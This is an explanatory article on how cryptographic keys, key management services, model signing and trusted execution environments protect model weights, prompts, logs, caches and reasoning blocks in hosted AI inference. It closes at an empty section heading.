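# Keys that protect AI inference in the cloud: model weights, prompts, logs, caches and signed outputs

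## The data and the keys in a hosted AI request

Most organisations that use a large language model send text over the internet to a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs the model and returns an answer. Attackers would like to steal the model, the customers' prompts and answers, and the records the company keeps afterwards, or to forge the signatures that some services put on the model's output. Cryptographic keys protect all of these. A key is a secret number, typically 256 bits long, and the protection is only as good as the rules on who may use it, for what and for how long.

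A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produced. A copy of the weights is for practical purposes a copy of the model. Inference is using the weights to compute an output from an input. Tenants are customers whose data or requests run on the same cloud service. They share machines because accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic, are expensive and few customers could keep one busy all day.

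### The path of one request

Suppose a hospital has built an application that summarises doctors' notes. The application puts a note into a prompt and sends it to the AI service over TLS, the protocol web browsers use for secure connections. The two ends of the connection agree on fresh session keys and use them to encrypt everything they send each other. OpenAI commits to TLS 1.2 or higher in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. TLS protects the note only until it reaches the machine where the connection ends, which may not belong to the AI company. For its American and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare so that decryption takes place inside the chosen region.

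The request also carries an API key, which is a password for programs and encrypts nothing. The service looks it up to identify the tenant, and uses that identity in every later decision about whose logs and cache entries apply. Anthropic ties a request more narrowly, to a workspace, which is a subdivision of the customer's organisation. Someone who steals the hospital's API key can send requests as the hospital without breaking any encryption. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) lists the theft of enterprise customers' credentials among the misuse the company had seen in the preceding months.

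Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes the two kinds of server that handle the note next. An API server turns the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, and runs most of the logic around the request. An inference server then runs the model on accelerators. Both need the prompt in readable form. Only the inference server needs the weights, so the company can store them encrypted and decrypt them in one small program on that server, the loader, which never releases them. A separate key server would provide the decryption key only after attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code the loader's machine is running. Anthropic presented this as early-stage research, not as a description of its running service.

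As the model reads the prompt, it computes arrays of intermediate numbers for each token, called key/value tensors. These "keys" have nothing to do with cryptography. If the hospital's next prompt opens with the same long instructions, the server can reuse the stored arrays from a prefix cache instead of computing them again. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, an entry lasts five minutes by default or an hour at extra cost, the two prompts must match exactly up to the marked point, and different organisations never share entries. Workspaces don't share them on Anthropic's own API either, but on Amazon's Bedrock platform entries are separated only by organisation. Other systems limit sharing by including a cache salt in the lookup. Anthropic keeps the arrays in memory and deletes them when they expire, while OpenAI may write them, encrypted, to storage on the GPU machines for up to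 24 hours.

The answer goes back over TLS. It may include a reasoning block, which holds the model's hidden reasoning in encrypted form for the customer to send back with the next request. Some services also return a receipt, a signed record tying the answer to the request. The service then writes a log. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the protection of others requires it. Customers whom OpenAI approves for "zero data retention" can have their content left out of these logs. A note that the hospital sends once therefore passes through the memory of two servers and may also be stored in a cache and, without that exemption, in a log.

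### Hiding, checking and signing

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble data and to restore it. The usual algorithm is AES with a 256-bit key. Encryption alone hides the data but does not stop anyone from changing it. In the common counter mode of AES, an attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, without knowing the key or the plaintext.

Authenticated encryption closes that gap. The standard interface, which McGrew (2008), in *RFC 5116*, set out, takes a key K, a nonce N (a value that must never repeat under the same key), the plaintext P and a fourth input A, the associated data:

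C = Encrypt(K, N, P, A)

P or an error = Decrypt(K, N, C, A)

The ciphertext C includes a short tag computed over both the scrambled text and A. If anyone has changed either one, decryption returns an error and no text. The usual choice, AES in Galois/Counter Mode (AES-GCM), works this way, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, uses it for all symmetric encryption in its key management service.

Associated data is information that need not be secret but must be the same at decryption as it was at encryption. Much of the separation between customers depends on it. Suppose the hospital and a clinic use the same service, which encrypts both their records with one key. Someone with write access to the database copies the hospital's encrypted record into the clinic's row, then asks the service, as the clinic, to display it. Without associated data, the service decrypts the record and shows it. If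 the service encrypted the record with A = "tenant: hospital", it supplies "tenant: clinic" when decrypting for the clinic, and decryption fails. Anthropic used a similar method for customers who brought their own keys. According to its *Configure AWS KMS for CMEK* from June 2026, it always included the identity of the customer's workspace in the associated data, so that a ciphertext made for one workspace would not decrypt for another.

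The tag proves that someone with the key made this ciphertext with these associated data. It does not prove when they made it or whether the same ciphertext has been received before. McGrew expressly left replay and access decisions outside the standard, so a system that needs either must add it. *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering, reports that altered reasoning blocks always produced an error, but unaltered old ones were accepted, even in a different customer account. The post infers that each provider probably encrypts every customer's reasoning under one global key. Whether or not that is right, the account cannot have been part of the associated data, because replay across accounts would then have failed.

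A digital signature lets outsiders verify data. The signer signs with a private key and publishes a mathematically related public key, which anyone can use to verify the signature but not to forge one. In authenticated encryption, checking a tag requires the secret key, so everyone able to check a tag could also have made it. That is fine inside one company, but a customer can't use such a tag to prove to a court or an auditor what a provider's model answered. Key pairs are also used for encryption and for agreeing on a shared secret, which is how the two ends of a TLS connection get their session keys.

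### Envelope encryption

A provider could send each piece of data to a central vault for encryption, but large data makes this hopeless. Google's key service accepts at most 64 KiB per call, so a weight file of 400 gigabytes would take about six million calls. Envelope encryption avoids this by using two layers of keys. A data encryption key (DEK) encrypts the data, and a key encryption key (KEK), which stays inside the key management service, encrypts only DEKs. For one log record of the hospital's, following the procedure in Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* and adding associated data, the steps are these:

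1. The logging server generates a random 256-bit DEK on the spot.
2. It encrypts the record with the DEK, with "tenant: hospital, record 17" as associated data.
3. It sends the DEK, all 32 bytes of it, to the key management service, which encrypts it under the hospital's KEK and returns the result. Engineers say that the service has wrapped the DEK.
4. The server stores the encrypted record and the wrapped DEK side by side, and erases the plain DEK from memory.

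To read a record, a server fetches it along with its wrapped data encryption key (DEK), asks the key management service to unwrap the DEK, decrypts the record and erases the DEK. The provider can safely store the wrapped DEK next to the data because the DEK is encrypted. To move the record to a different key encryption key (KEK), the provider re-encrypts the 32-byte DEK rather than the whole record, which saves a great deal of work when the data is a weight file.

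Google Cloud adds two rules for DEKs: generate a new one at every write, and never use the same one for two users' data. A single KEK may wrap any number of DEKs, which keeps the vault small but means that separate DEKs alone don't isolate tenants from each other. If a server has permission to unwrap everything under a shared KEK, an intruder on that server can open every tenant's records.

The KEK can be encrypted with another key, and that key with another, but the last key has to exist unencrypted somewhere. AWS keeps it in the memory of a hardware security module, a hardened device built to use keys without releasing them, and normally replaces it every day.

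### What a key management service changes

A key management service (KMS) holds KEKs and signing keys and offers a few operations on them: encrypt, decrypt, generate a data key, sign and verify. A caller names a key and an operation. The service checks the caller's identity against the key's policy, performs the operation internally, records it in an audit log and returns the result without exposing the KEK.

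Reading the data therefore depends on having permission to request decryption from the KMS. A thief who steals a disk of encrypted records and wrapped DEKs cannot read the records without that permission. An attacker who takes over a server with permission can read them without stealing a key, because the KMS will unwrap the DEKs on request. The owner can see this misuse in a log and stop it, which isn't possible when the key itself leaks as a file. The stop is not instant, because the KMS cannot revoke DEKs it has already unwrapped, and servers often keep these for a while to reduce calls to the KMS. For customers' own keys, Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* gives a delay of about an hour between disabling the key and the company losing the ability to read the data.

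The policy that grants permission to use a key now needs the care people used to give to the key itself. In the June 2026 guide, Anthropic warned customers about a field in Amazon's set-up wizard. Entering Anthropic's account number there grants the whole account more operations than it needs, with no condition on the associated data, and the set-up test still passes. Anthropic's newer *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* requires such a condition. Verification fails unless the policy allows encryption and decryption only when the request carries the customer's organisation ID. The page also tells customers to copy the identity they authorise from the published page, never from an email or a chat. A customer who authorised an impostor's identity would give the impostor the right to decrypt, even though the keys never left the vault.

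### Who controls the KEK

In most services, the provider manages the encryption keys by default. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest* describes this as the default and the customer's own key as an option. Customers don't have to set up provider-managed keys of this kind, but they can't inspect them either. AWS calls its version AWS owned keys and says customers cannot change the key policy, audit the keys' use or delete them. An older type of AWS key lets customers see the policy and the log but not change anything.

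With a customer-managed key, the KEK stays in the customer's own cloud KMS account, and the AI company gets permission to use it. In OpenAI's scheme, OpenAI generates the DEK, asks the customer's KMS to wrap it, and stores the wrapped copy as metadata on the encrypted file. OpenAI's role needs only encrypt and decrypt rights. The customer's log records every unwrapping, and the customer can withdraw the permission. If the customer accidentally destroys the key, neither company can recover the data.

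The most cautious customers keep the key outside the cloud. AWS's *External key stores* describes an arrangement in which Amazon's KMS encrypts a DEK with its own key, then sends the result through proxy software run by the customer to the customer's key manager, which adds a second layer of encryption. Neither side can then decrypt alone, and if the customer disconnects the proxy, decryption stops except where a service still has a DEK in its cache. Every key operation also depends on the customer's equipment and network, and AWS recommends a round trip of 35 milliseconds or less. AWS advises most customers against the arrangement because, in its view, the risks to availability and speed outweigh the perceived gain. AWS has a commercial interest in that opinion, but the outage risk is clear. In Google's counterpart, described in Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management*, each request for a key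 includes a stated reason, and the customer can approve or deny the request.

Moving the KEK changes who can refuse a decryption and who sees the log, but not who reads the data once the KMS has allowed the decryption. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced schemes in 2026 that keep monitoring logs under customers' keys while automated systems scan them for misuse. The newsletter The Batch objected in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* that a company's systems can still access data kept from its staff, because software has to decrypt a log before it can scan it. The objection holds for any custody arrangement in which the provider's software reads the data.

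### The assets and their keys

In the table, "using" a key covers both stealing it and getting a KMS to apply it. For stored data, the attacker also needs the ciphertext.

| Asset | Key | Who normally holds it | What an attacker gains by using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A DEK for the weight files, under a KEK | The model's developer, in a KMS or key server | A working copy of the model, which no later revocation can take back |
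| Prompts in transit | TLS session keys, new for each connection; a long-lived private key that proves the server's identity | Both ends hold the session keys; the provider or its network contractor holds the private key | With session keys, the contents of one connection; with the private key, the power to pose as the service |
| Stored prompts and logs | DEKs under a KEK | The provider, or the customer if it brings its own key | Every record under that KEK, for one tenant or for all of them |
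| Cache entries | A storage key if the cache goes to disk; in memory, often only a tenant identity or cache salt in the lookup | The provider | With the storage key, the intermediate results of recent prompts; with the salt, a way to test whether a tenant has sent a given text |
| Reasoning blocks | An authenticated-encryption key, probably one for each provider | The provider | The model's hidden reasoning, and the power to forge blocks that the service accepts as genuine |
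| Signed outputs | A private signing key | The provider, or protected hardware that generated it | False answers that pass verification |

None of the storage keys in the table protects data while a model computes on it. Encryption at rest protects a stolen disk or a copied backup. While the accelerator answers the hospital's prompt, the weights, the note and the partial answer are all unencrypted in memory, whoever holds the KEK. An administrator or intruder with full control of that machine can read them, and the KMS log would show only the ordinary unwrapping that started the work. Trusted execution environments, areas of a machine whose memory the operator is not meant to read, are designed to narrow this gap. In 2025, however, Anthropic still considered the methods for sharing encrypted memory between a host and its accelerator immature. In the meantime it relied on its cloud suppliers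 to secure the buildings and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones.

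## Encrypting stored model weights

Model weights are usually stored as files in cloud storage, on the disks of inference servers and in backups, and a thief needs only one copy. The research organisation RAND (2024) noted in a study of weight theft that the files of the largest models already took up terabytes. To run a stolen model, a thief would need its architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal, and computing power costing less than half a cent per thousand tokens. If the owner has encrypted the files, the thief must also get the data encryption key (DEK) unwrapped.

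### Cutting a terabyte into chunks

AES-GCM can't encrypt a very large weight file in one operation, which would be the simplest approach. It joins a nonce to a 32-bit counter, encrypts them to get 16 random-looking bytes, combines these with the next 16 bytes of the file, and increases the counter by one. After about four billion steps, the counter would return to its starting value and produce the same bytes again, which would expose the data. NIST, the American standards agency, therefore limits a message to 2^39 − 256 bits (32 bytes short of 64 GiB) in its 2007 standard, SP 800-38D. A one-terabyte file is more than 14 times that size.

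Even a message of the permitted length would be awkward. A program should not use decrypted data until it has checked the tag, and it can't check the tag until it has processed the whole message. It would have to set aside up to 64 GiB before using any of it. Smaller chunks solve both problems:

1. The packaging program generates a random 256-bit DEK for this version of the model and uses it for nothing else.
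2. It cuts the file into chunks of 64 MiB (67,108,864 bytes). One terabyte, or 10^12 bytes, gives 14,901 full chunks and a last one of about 11 MB.
3. It encrypts each chunk separately, with its own nonce and with associated data that state the model, the version, the chunk's number and the total number of chunks.
4. It has the KMS wrap the DEK under a KEK, stores the wrapped copy with the encrypted chunks, nonces and tags, and erases the plain DEK.

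For chunk i, the program computes

C_i = Encrypt(DEK, N_i, P_i, "model M, version 3, chunk i of 14,902")

The nonces and tags take up 28 bytes per chunk, or about 417 kilobytes for the whole terabyte. A server can fetch and decrypt many chunks at once, and if one arrives damaged, it fetches only that one again.

The associated data are needed because each tag covers only its own chunk. Without the chunk numbers, someone with write access to the storage could swap chunk 12 with chunk 9,000 and every tag would still verify. Without the total, they could delete the last thousand chunks unnoticed. The version lets the loader detect when someone has replaced the entire set with an older one and its wrapped DEK, but only if the loader gets the expected version from somewhere other than that storage.

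Each chunk holds 2^22 blocks of 16 bytes, about a thousandth of the permitted length. The standard also limits each key to 2^32 encryptions with random nonces, because two of the 96-bit nonces might coincide. The chance of a coincidence among n chunks is roughly n²/2^97, or about 1.4 in 10^21 for 14,902 chunks. One DEK could encrypt the whole model about 288,000 times before reaching the limit. With chunks of 4 KiB, a common disk-page size, a terabyte would take 244 million encryptions, and the key would pass the limit during the eighteenth copy. The security company Pattern Labs and the AI company Anthropic warn in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) that the size of weights makes such limits easier to hit, even when an owner only re-encrypts the same model.

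*AEAD Limits* (Günther, 2026), a draft on how much data one key can safely protect, allows each combination of key and nonce to be used only once. If two chunks share both, anyone who has both ciphertexts can combine them to cancel out the encryption and get the difference between the two plaintexts. The attacker can also work out the secret value behind the tags and forge new ones. Using the chunk number as the nonce prevents random repeats, but it is safe only if the DEK never encrypts a second version of the model. Otherwise chunk 5 of the old version and chunk 5 of the new one would share a key and a nonce.

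NIST is revising the standard, and its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) announced that tags shorter than 96 bits will be dropped. It also proposed a wider variant, wGCM, with 192-bit nonces and perhaps 2^64 encryptions per key. In June 2026 NIST had not yet written a draft. Ericsson (2025) had asked for stricter limits than today's, partly because an attacker's chance of forging a tag rises with the length of the message. For a 64 MiB chunk with a 128-bit tag, that chance is about 1 in 2^106 per attempt, so the scheme above has a wide margin whichever way NIST decides.

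### How Amazon Bedrock gets permission to decrypt

Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service can import their own model or fine-tune one of Amazon's, meaning train it further on their own data. Fine-tuning may change all the weights, or it may produce an adapter, a small file of adjustments that a server applies on top of a shared base model. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* warns that a fine-tuned model can repeat some of its training data in its answers. If the hospital from the earlier example fine-tunes a model on its doctors' notes, it should therefore guard the resulting file as carefully as the notes. If it includes confidential notes by mistake, AWS advises deleting the model, filtering the data and training again, because encrypting the weights does not remove the notes from them.

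Bedrock uses AWS owned keys by default, but the hospital can choose a customer-managed key. For imported models, AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models* describes encryption with the customer's key as a second layer on top of Amazon's. Bedrock gets permission to use a key in the hospital's account through grants, which are entries on a KMS key that allow a named party to perform listed operations.

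When the hospital starts a fine-tuning job and specifies its key, Bedrock uses the hospital's authority to create a primary grant for itself. This grant allows Bedrock to look up the key, generate wrapped DEKs, decrypt them and create further grants. For each background task, such as fine-tuning, copying or importing a model, Bedrock creates a secondary grant that allows fewer operations and can't be used to create other grants. Bedrock retires the secondary grant when the task ends, and the primary grant when the hospital deletes the model. Attackers who take over a task can therefore use the hospital's key only until the task ends, unless they also gain access to the primary grant.

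Access to the same key determines which hospital staff may use the model. Bedrock stores a small ciphertext beside the model and decrypts it to check that the caller's role has access to the key. AWS's template policy allows four operations for staff who train models and only decryption for staff who use them. AWS also recommends a condition that accepts these requests only when they come through Bedrock. Without it, an employee could send a wrapped DEK directly to the KMS for decryption.

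The hospital can end Bedrock's access to the key by revoking the grant or changing the key policy, though a policy change may take a short time to spread through the KMS.

### Editing the policy instead of stealing the key

The power to change a key policy is also the weakest point in this setup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who has taken over the model owner's administrator account at the cloud provider. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and looks up which KMS key protects them. With one edit to that key's policy, the attacker gains permission to have the KMS decrypt the weights.

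One DEK encrypted all 14,902 chunks, so the attacker needs only one KMS call to decrypt the whole terabyte, and limiting the number of calls would not help. That call doesn't stand out in the log, because every inference server makes a similar one when it starts. An alert on policy edits is more useful because legitimate edits are rare, but it helps only if someone acts on it before the attacker finishes copying.

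An owner may strictly limit who can decrypt the weights but only loosely restrict who can edit the policy that sets those limits. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the policy can, in effect, read the weights. The owner should count these people among those with access. An attacker needs to compromise only one of them, by deceiving an employee, infecting a workstation, finding a leaked access token or recruiting an insider.

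To protect weights, RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code. Against state attackers, it also recommends delaying changes to the code that handles weights by at least 24 hours, so that others have time to notice and block them. It counts configuration files that affect security as sensitive, and a key policy is one. These rules work only if the cloud administrator cannot switch them off, which is hard to arrange when everything runs in one account.

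### Three places to run the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to host the KMS that protects the weights. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own KMS, in an account belonging to the model's owner. The provider has already built and hardened it, and some providers support policies that release keys only to verified code in a trusted execution environment (TEE). However, this option is still exposed to the policy edit. The provider also runs the KMS and could bypass its rules, so an owner who doesn't want to trust the provider gains little from it.

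The owner can also build a KMS and run it on its own machine, perhaps in its own building or with a different cloud company. An attacker in the first cloud account then can't edit the policy that controls the keys. But key requests have to cross an outside network, and the owner has to protect that connection, protect the stored keys and correctly check the hardware's signed statements about the code requesting them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the last two challenging engineering tasks, and a small team could easily do them worse than Amazon or Google does. An attacker who takes over the account of one of the machine's administrators may also be able to change its rules.

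The third choice is to run the KMS inside the same TEE that runs the model. The key is generated there and never leaves, and no request crosses a network. However, some TEEs built on virtual machines have no permanent storage of their own and no repeatable source of secret random numbers, so a restart wipes the key. The owner can keep the TEE running permanently and hold the key in its encrypted memory, but this takes more engineering. An unplanned restart would still make every file encrypted with that key unreadable, so the owner needs another protected copy of the weights.

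The best of the three depends on the model. For a hospital's adapter, the cloud provider's own KMS, with few people allowed to edit the policy, is probably safer than anything the hospital could build. A developer whose model would interest foreign governments has more reason to accept the drawbacks of the TEE.

Wherever the KMS runs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise owners to log every decryption of the weights. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when an inference server needs to load the weights. This is practical because a server needs the DEK when it starts, not for each prompt. While the KMS is disconnected, even an attacker with valid permission can't call it. However, a server that crashes during that time can't reload the model until a person or an automatic process reconnects the KMS, and an automatic process gives attackers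 another target.

### Refusing a swapped file

AES-GCM detects changes made by anyone who lacks the key. But an attacker with permission to wrap keys doesn't need the original DEK. They can generate a new one, encrypt an altered model with it, have the KMS wrap the new DEK under the usual KEK, and replace the real files with the result. Every tag verifies because the attacker computed it with that key. The loader therefore needs proof of who made the file, which the owner provides by signing it with a private key that the storage and inference systems never hold.

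Altered weights are hard to detect in any other way. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation, explains that people can tell whether a model is malicious only by running it, not by inspecting its weights. Maruseac mentions cases of interns who sabotaged other interns' training by tampering with a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, from which training later resumed. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, security researchers have uploaded models under the name of Meta's Llama to show that users can't rely on a familiar name.

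Signing a model starts with hashing its files. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any byte of the file does. In OpenSSF Model Signing, a format that Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced, the signer lists the name and hash of every file in the model in a manifest, and one signature covers them all. NVIDIA signs models this way and includes the configuration and the tokenizer (the part that turns text into tokens) along with the weights, since changing either could alter what the model does. The signature sits in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. A processor core that hashes two gigabytes a second needs more than eight minutes for a terabyte, so hashing many files in parallel saves time.

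To verify a model, the loader checks the signature on the manifest, checks that the signer is the expected one, and recomputes each hash. It refuses the model if any hash differs. The command-line tool in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* asks the user to supply the identity that the signer claims. Without the identity check, a manifest signed by an impostor would pass, because the signature itself is valid.

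The format accepts ordinary company keys, but OpenSSF recommends Sigstore's "keyless" signing, in which signers prove their identity by logging in and have no long-lived private key to lose. But an attacker who takes over the login account can sign as its owner.

In July 2026, Maruseac reported that NVIDIA signed the new models on its hub, and that Kaggle, another model-sharing site, generated signatures on upload and checked them on its own servers. Maruseac described automatic checks in PyTorch and JAX, the software most developers use to load models, as a future possibility. Until those exist, a user has to either run the check or trust a hub that has run it, and then keep the file where nobody can change it before loading.

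Signatures and encryption work best together if the owner signs the hashes of the unencrypted files. The owner can then re-encrypt the model under a new DEK without signing it again, and the loader checks the hashes after decrypting. Converting the model breaks the signature. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, changes practically every byte, so the quantised model needs its own signature. OpenSSF's working group is designing a second version of the format that can also record that one model was made by quantising another. One proposal puts each such statement on its own line of a single file, but someone could then delete a line without anyone noticing. As of July, the group had not settled the question.

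A valid signature shows who released a file and that the file has not changed since it was signed. If someone poisoned the model before the owner signed it, the signature will still be valid.

### Unencrypted copies

Unless a model is trained inside a TEE, which is rare, its finished weights first sit unencrypted in the owner's storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two remedies. The owner can harden the training servers and destroy the readable files as soon as the encrypted version exists, or it can train and package the model inside a TEE so that even its own staff never have a readable copy. Destroying the files is far easier, but any earlier automatic backup would survive. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that insecure backups can defeat the whole scheme.

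Converting a model creates another copy of its weights. A program that quantises a model, for example, reads the weights unencrypted and writes a new file. A one-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per weight shrinks to about 250 gigabytes at 4 bits, and RAND assumes that a 4-bit copy still performs well enough to be worth stealing. It adds that, for some models built from many partly independent "experts", a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. Even a fragment left in a temporary folder can therefore be a security risk. The conversion program should write its output directly as encrypted chunks, under a new DEK, and leave no intermediate file behind.

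Cloud defaults can also leave copies of the weights outside the owner's control. According to AWS's *Key Management* page, Amazon's SageMaker training service lets customers choose a KMS key for storage buckets and for the volumes attached to training machines. Some machines also have built-in disks, which a hardware module on the machine encrypts with a key customers can't choose. This protects a checkpoint if someone steals the disk, but the customer can't make the checkpoint unreadable by disabling its own key, and the customer's KMS log won't show who read it.

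RAND recommends restricting copying itself. At its second security level, an organisation either prevents stray copies or regularly searches its network for them. At the third, it keeps the weights in a small number of central places, and staff work with them only through interfaces that make copying hard. RAND acknowledges that much popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings breaks this rule by giving full access to the weights. Researchers therefore have to change their tools or move to an isolated network.

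### What RAND's security levels ask of the keys

RAND sorted attackers into five classes and described the minimum measures likely to stop each. AI companies and their critics now often refer to the resulting security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks about encrypted weights and their keys |
|---|---|---|
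| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt weights with at least a 128-bit key, in storage and on untrusted networks; log access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Use at least 256-bit encryption; keep all keys in a KMS; require authentication to use them; keep weights off laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keep weights and keys on machines that no less secure application and no other organisation uses; require several people to approve each full copy |
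| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Generate the weight key inside a TEE and store it only there; run only audited, signed code in the TEE; limit the rate of output in hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Provide no alternative way to retrieve a lost key; keep the weights themselves in an isolated network or in specialised tamper-proof devices |

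An ordinary cloud KMS satisfies SL2, but a literal reading of SL3 excludes it because the provider's key hardware serves many customers at once. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which is government guidance, falls between the two levels. It asks organisations to encrypt weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, but doesn't require the module to be dedicated to one organisation. SL4 requires the KMS to run inside the TEE.

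SL4 also requires a TEE that withstands physical attack, and RAND noted in 2024 that the confidential-computing features of GPUs did not. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first draft of requirements for SL5 published in March 2026, found that makers of commercial AI chips still excluded physical attacks from the threats they defend against, and that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depended on a TEE in the host's processor. The draft would require a separate key store inside each accelerator that the host machine cannot read. Chip makers need years to add such a feature, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, who wrote the draft, hope to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029.

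The limit on output rate protects weights much better than it protects keys. In one of RAND's examples for SL3, a server that holds the weights may send out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a thief would need about 285 years to extract one terabyte of weights, or 71 years for the 4-bit version, but less than a third of a second to extract the 32-byte DEK. The limit therefore helps only if it also applies to the encrypted file. If the file is in an ordinary storage bucket, a thief can copy it at full speed and decrypt it after obtaining the key.

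Adapters are also small enough to steal despite limits on output. A thief could copy a 200-megabyte adapter from the same server in three weeks, and would then have the complete product if anyone can download the base model. RAND says that limiting output may stop working if small models become dangerous. It already does little to protect customers' adapters, so their security depends almost entirely on the keys and on who may use them.

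RAND presents the levels as rough benchmarks based on interviews with about thirty experts, not as a certification standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

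## Giving decryption keys only to verified hardware

A key management service (KMS) that gives keys to an authorised server will also give them to an intruder on that server. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the KMS can be set to release a key only to a particular program running on a genuine chip that blocks the machine's operator from accessing the program's memory. Customers can use the same mechanism to encrypt prompts so that only that program can read them.

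### TEEs on processors and GPUs

Most cloud TEEs protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. According to the *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, an AI company that sells such a service, the processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that it generates, never exposes to software and destroys at shutdown. The cloud company's administrators can still start and stop the machine, but if they copy its memory they get ciphertext. Intel's older SGX protects a single program instead. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found TDX considerably easier to use. But TDX users have to trust a whole operating system inside the VM, while SGX users have to trust only a small library.

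The data is still unencrypted inside the processor during computation. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by computing directly on encrypted data. But *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes the design of an open-source confidential inference service, gives a speed of about 0.2 tokens per second for one recent homomorphic system. At that rate, a 128-token answer takes more than ten minutes.

Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to extend to them. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode. In this mode, the confidential VM and the GPU set up an encrypted session for all data sent between them. The VM decrypts the weights or the prompt in its own protected memory, then encrypts them again for the GPU. The GPU rejects reads from outside the VM and turns off the fine-grained timers and profiling tools that could leak what it is computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also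 describe a way to attach an ordinary accelerator to a processor's TEE, but the data then crosses the connection unencrypted, and they warn that the approach is not airtight.

Accounts differ on whether the H100 encrypts its memory. OpenPcc's designers describe it as encrypted, as do Biderman, Narayan and Ré in *Mind the Trust Gap*, a Stanford prototype from 2025. Chrapek and colleagues write that the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor its links to other GPUs, and that the newer Blackwell generation encrypts both. Their account is more specific, because it treats the memory, the links and the connection to the processor separately. The difference matters mainly if an attacker can probe the chip itself, since the GPU blocks access from the host's software either way.

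### What an attestation contains

The key that signs an attestation traces back to a secret the manufacturer built into the chip. A typical attestation includes:

- measurements, which are hashes of the firmware, the operating system and the program that the machine loaded at launch;
- the security status of the processor, such as whether it has the latest patches;
- whether anyone can attach a debugger to the TEE;
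- a nonce from whoever is checking, which shows that the statement is fresh;
- a field that the program inside the TEE can fill with data of its own.

A GPU produces a similar report about its model, firmware and debugging settings. Cohere and OpenPcc both send the processor and GPU reports to Intel Trust Authority, a checking service that returns one signed token covering both. OpenPcc's designers consider it essential that one company runs the AI service and a different one vouches for the hardware. They fault Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles the cloud part of Apple's AI features, because Apple makes the chips, certifies them and runs the service.

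The measurements describe what the machine loaded when it started. If an attacker later exploits a bug in the program, the measurements stay the same and the attestation still passes.

### Releasing the key to the weights

Take the one-terabyte model from the previous section, which the owner encrypted under one data encryption key (DEK). Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design for getting that DEK into a TEE:

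1. The host machine copies the encrypted chunks and the wrapped DEK into the TEE.
2. The loader, running in the TEE, generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
3. It asks the hardware for an attestation with the temporary public key in the free field, and sends this to the KMS with the wrapped DEK.
4. The KMS verifies the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved programs.
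5. If they match, the KMS unwraps the DEK, encrypts it to the temporary public key and returns it.
6. The loader decrypts the DEK with its private key and then decrypts the chunks.

The host relays all these messages but can't read the secrets in them. If it replaces the public key in the attestation with its own, the hardware's signature no longer verifies. It can record the KMS's reply but can't decrypt it without the private key in the TEE.

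The loader must then pass the weights to the GPUs through the encrypted connection. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. The speed is limited because only one processor core at a time can encrypt data for a given GPU. At that rate, eight GPUs would take about 13 seconds to load a terabyte of weights split equally among them.

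The approved list needs as much care as the key. If the KMS accepts a TEE in debug mode, an attacker can read the DEK with a debugger. If the owner replaces a flawed version 7 of the loader with version 8 but leaves version 7 on the list, an attacker can start version 7 on genuine hardware, let it get the DEK from the KMS and use the flaw to extract the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" and advise owners to remove a program's access when they retire it.

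NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes attested release for a company that wants to run someone else's model on its own machines. The model provider encrypts the weights and decides which measurements to approve. A separate key-release authority holds the approved values and configures the KMS. The company's platform team runs the machines but never holds the model keys, and by default the key-release authority has no control over the machines. Stealing the weights therefore requires subverting the key-release authority, the approved program or the hardware.

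The pattern also works for keys other than those for the weights. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a design in which the inference service and a separate ledger service check each other's attestation. The ledger service then gives the inference service the key to users' stored conversations, and the inference service keeps that key inside its own boundary.

### Encrypting a prompt so that only the TEE can read it

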